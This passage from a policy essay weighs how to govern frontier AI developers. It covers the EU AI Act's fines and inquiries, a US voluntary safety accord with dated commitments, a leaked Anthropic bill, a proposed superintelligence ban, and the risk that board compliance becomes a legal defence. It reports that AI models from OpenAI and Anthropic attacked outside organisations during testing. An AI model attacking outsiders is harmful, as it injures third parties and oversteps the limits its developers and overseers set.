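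Ramakrishnan has become more favourable to regulation since arguing in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed rules might be premature. The 2026 article says that highly dangerous abilities are now emerging, and that independent experts or officials need the power to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

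### Rules in force and rules proposed

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine AI developers up to 3% of their yearly sales. A company with sales of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, which is small compared with the $50 billion that the hypothetical release might earn. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market is therefore the more serious threat.

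The European Commission has begun inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

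The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Both companies' systems attacked outsiders during tests, before any release. Stanciuc mentions the possible counterargument that the incidents showed a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act will not cover the stage at which these attacks happened, and a directors' duty covering training and internal use would fill the gap.

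The two also differ in geographical reach. The EU can regulate any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. Directors' duties normally follow the law of the place where a company is incorporated, so a Delaware statute would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic everywhere but not to a Chinese competitor.

In the United States, the most recent federal measure is voluntary. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they have since agreed:

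- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. Without a shift in legal duties, the committee can also read an alarming report and do nothing. A shift could make these promises more useful, because directors who ignored an auditor's warning would risk breaking the law. The auditor's report would also give a court independent evidence of what the board knew.

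A bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophic risk was imminent. Politico published the confidential draft in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The imminence requirement resembles the late trigger in *Sequana*. The government could hardly call the 1.2% chance of disaster that the hypothetical board faced in June an imminent catastrophe, so a duty that had already begun by then would add a good deal to the bill's protection.

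The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough". If the final version were too broad, it might also override any new duty a state places on directors.

The most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and Congress has not passed it. Like Germany's duty to file for insolvency, it would take the decision away from directors. It would also bind every American developer, so none could use a domestic rival as an excuse. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would catch existing systems. Under a ban, a duty to weigh the public's interests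 would matter mainly for permitted systems and for directors deciding whether to report that a new model had a forbidden trait.

### When the duty becomes a defence

Shifting legal duties would add least where a regulator already saw every test result and could stop a release. Directors would still decide how much to spend on safety research and how frankly to report problems, but a second set of rules about ordering tests and reading the results would mostly add paperwork.

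That paperwork could do harm if it helped the company in court. After a disaster, a developer accused of negligence could produce minutes showing that its board had spent the legally required six hours considering the public. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts normally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. They warn that if a legislature went further and protected companies that follow the rules, developers would have less reason to do more than the rules require. Strict liability would avoid the problem, because the company would be liable however careful it had been.

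The same article describes a "winner's curse", in which the developers most eager to release are those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose five companies build equally risky models with a true 2% chance of disaster, and their boards estimate it at 0.3%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. If each would cancel its release at an estimate above 0.5%, only the company that estimated 0.3% goes ahead. Its directors have honestly weighed the public's interests, and their minutes would show that. A rule requiring particular safeguards from all five would not depend on their estimates.

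Lawmakers could limit the damage by stating that directors' compliance is neither a defence for the company nor a reason for a regulator not to act. The Future of Life Institute's bill similarly leaves other legal claims intact.

Victims' lawyers would want the board's papers too, so the risk of punitive damages would give directors another reason to write less. Keeping the papers out of court would encourage directors to be frank but deprive victims of evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests a better remedy, which is to impose extra damages on companies that failed to investigate or disclose the harm they caused. If those damages were large enough, a company would pay more if it had no report than if it had an alarming one.
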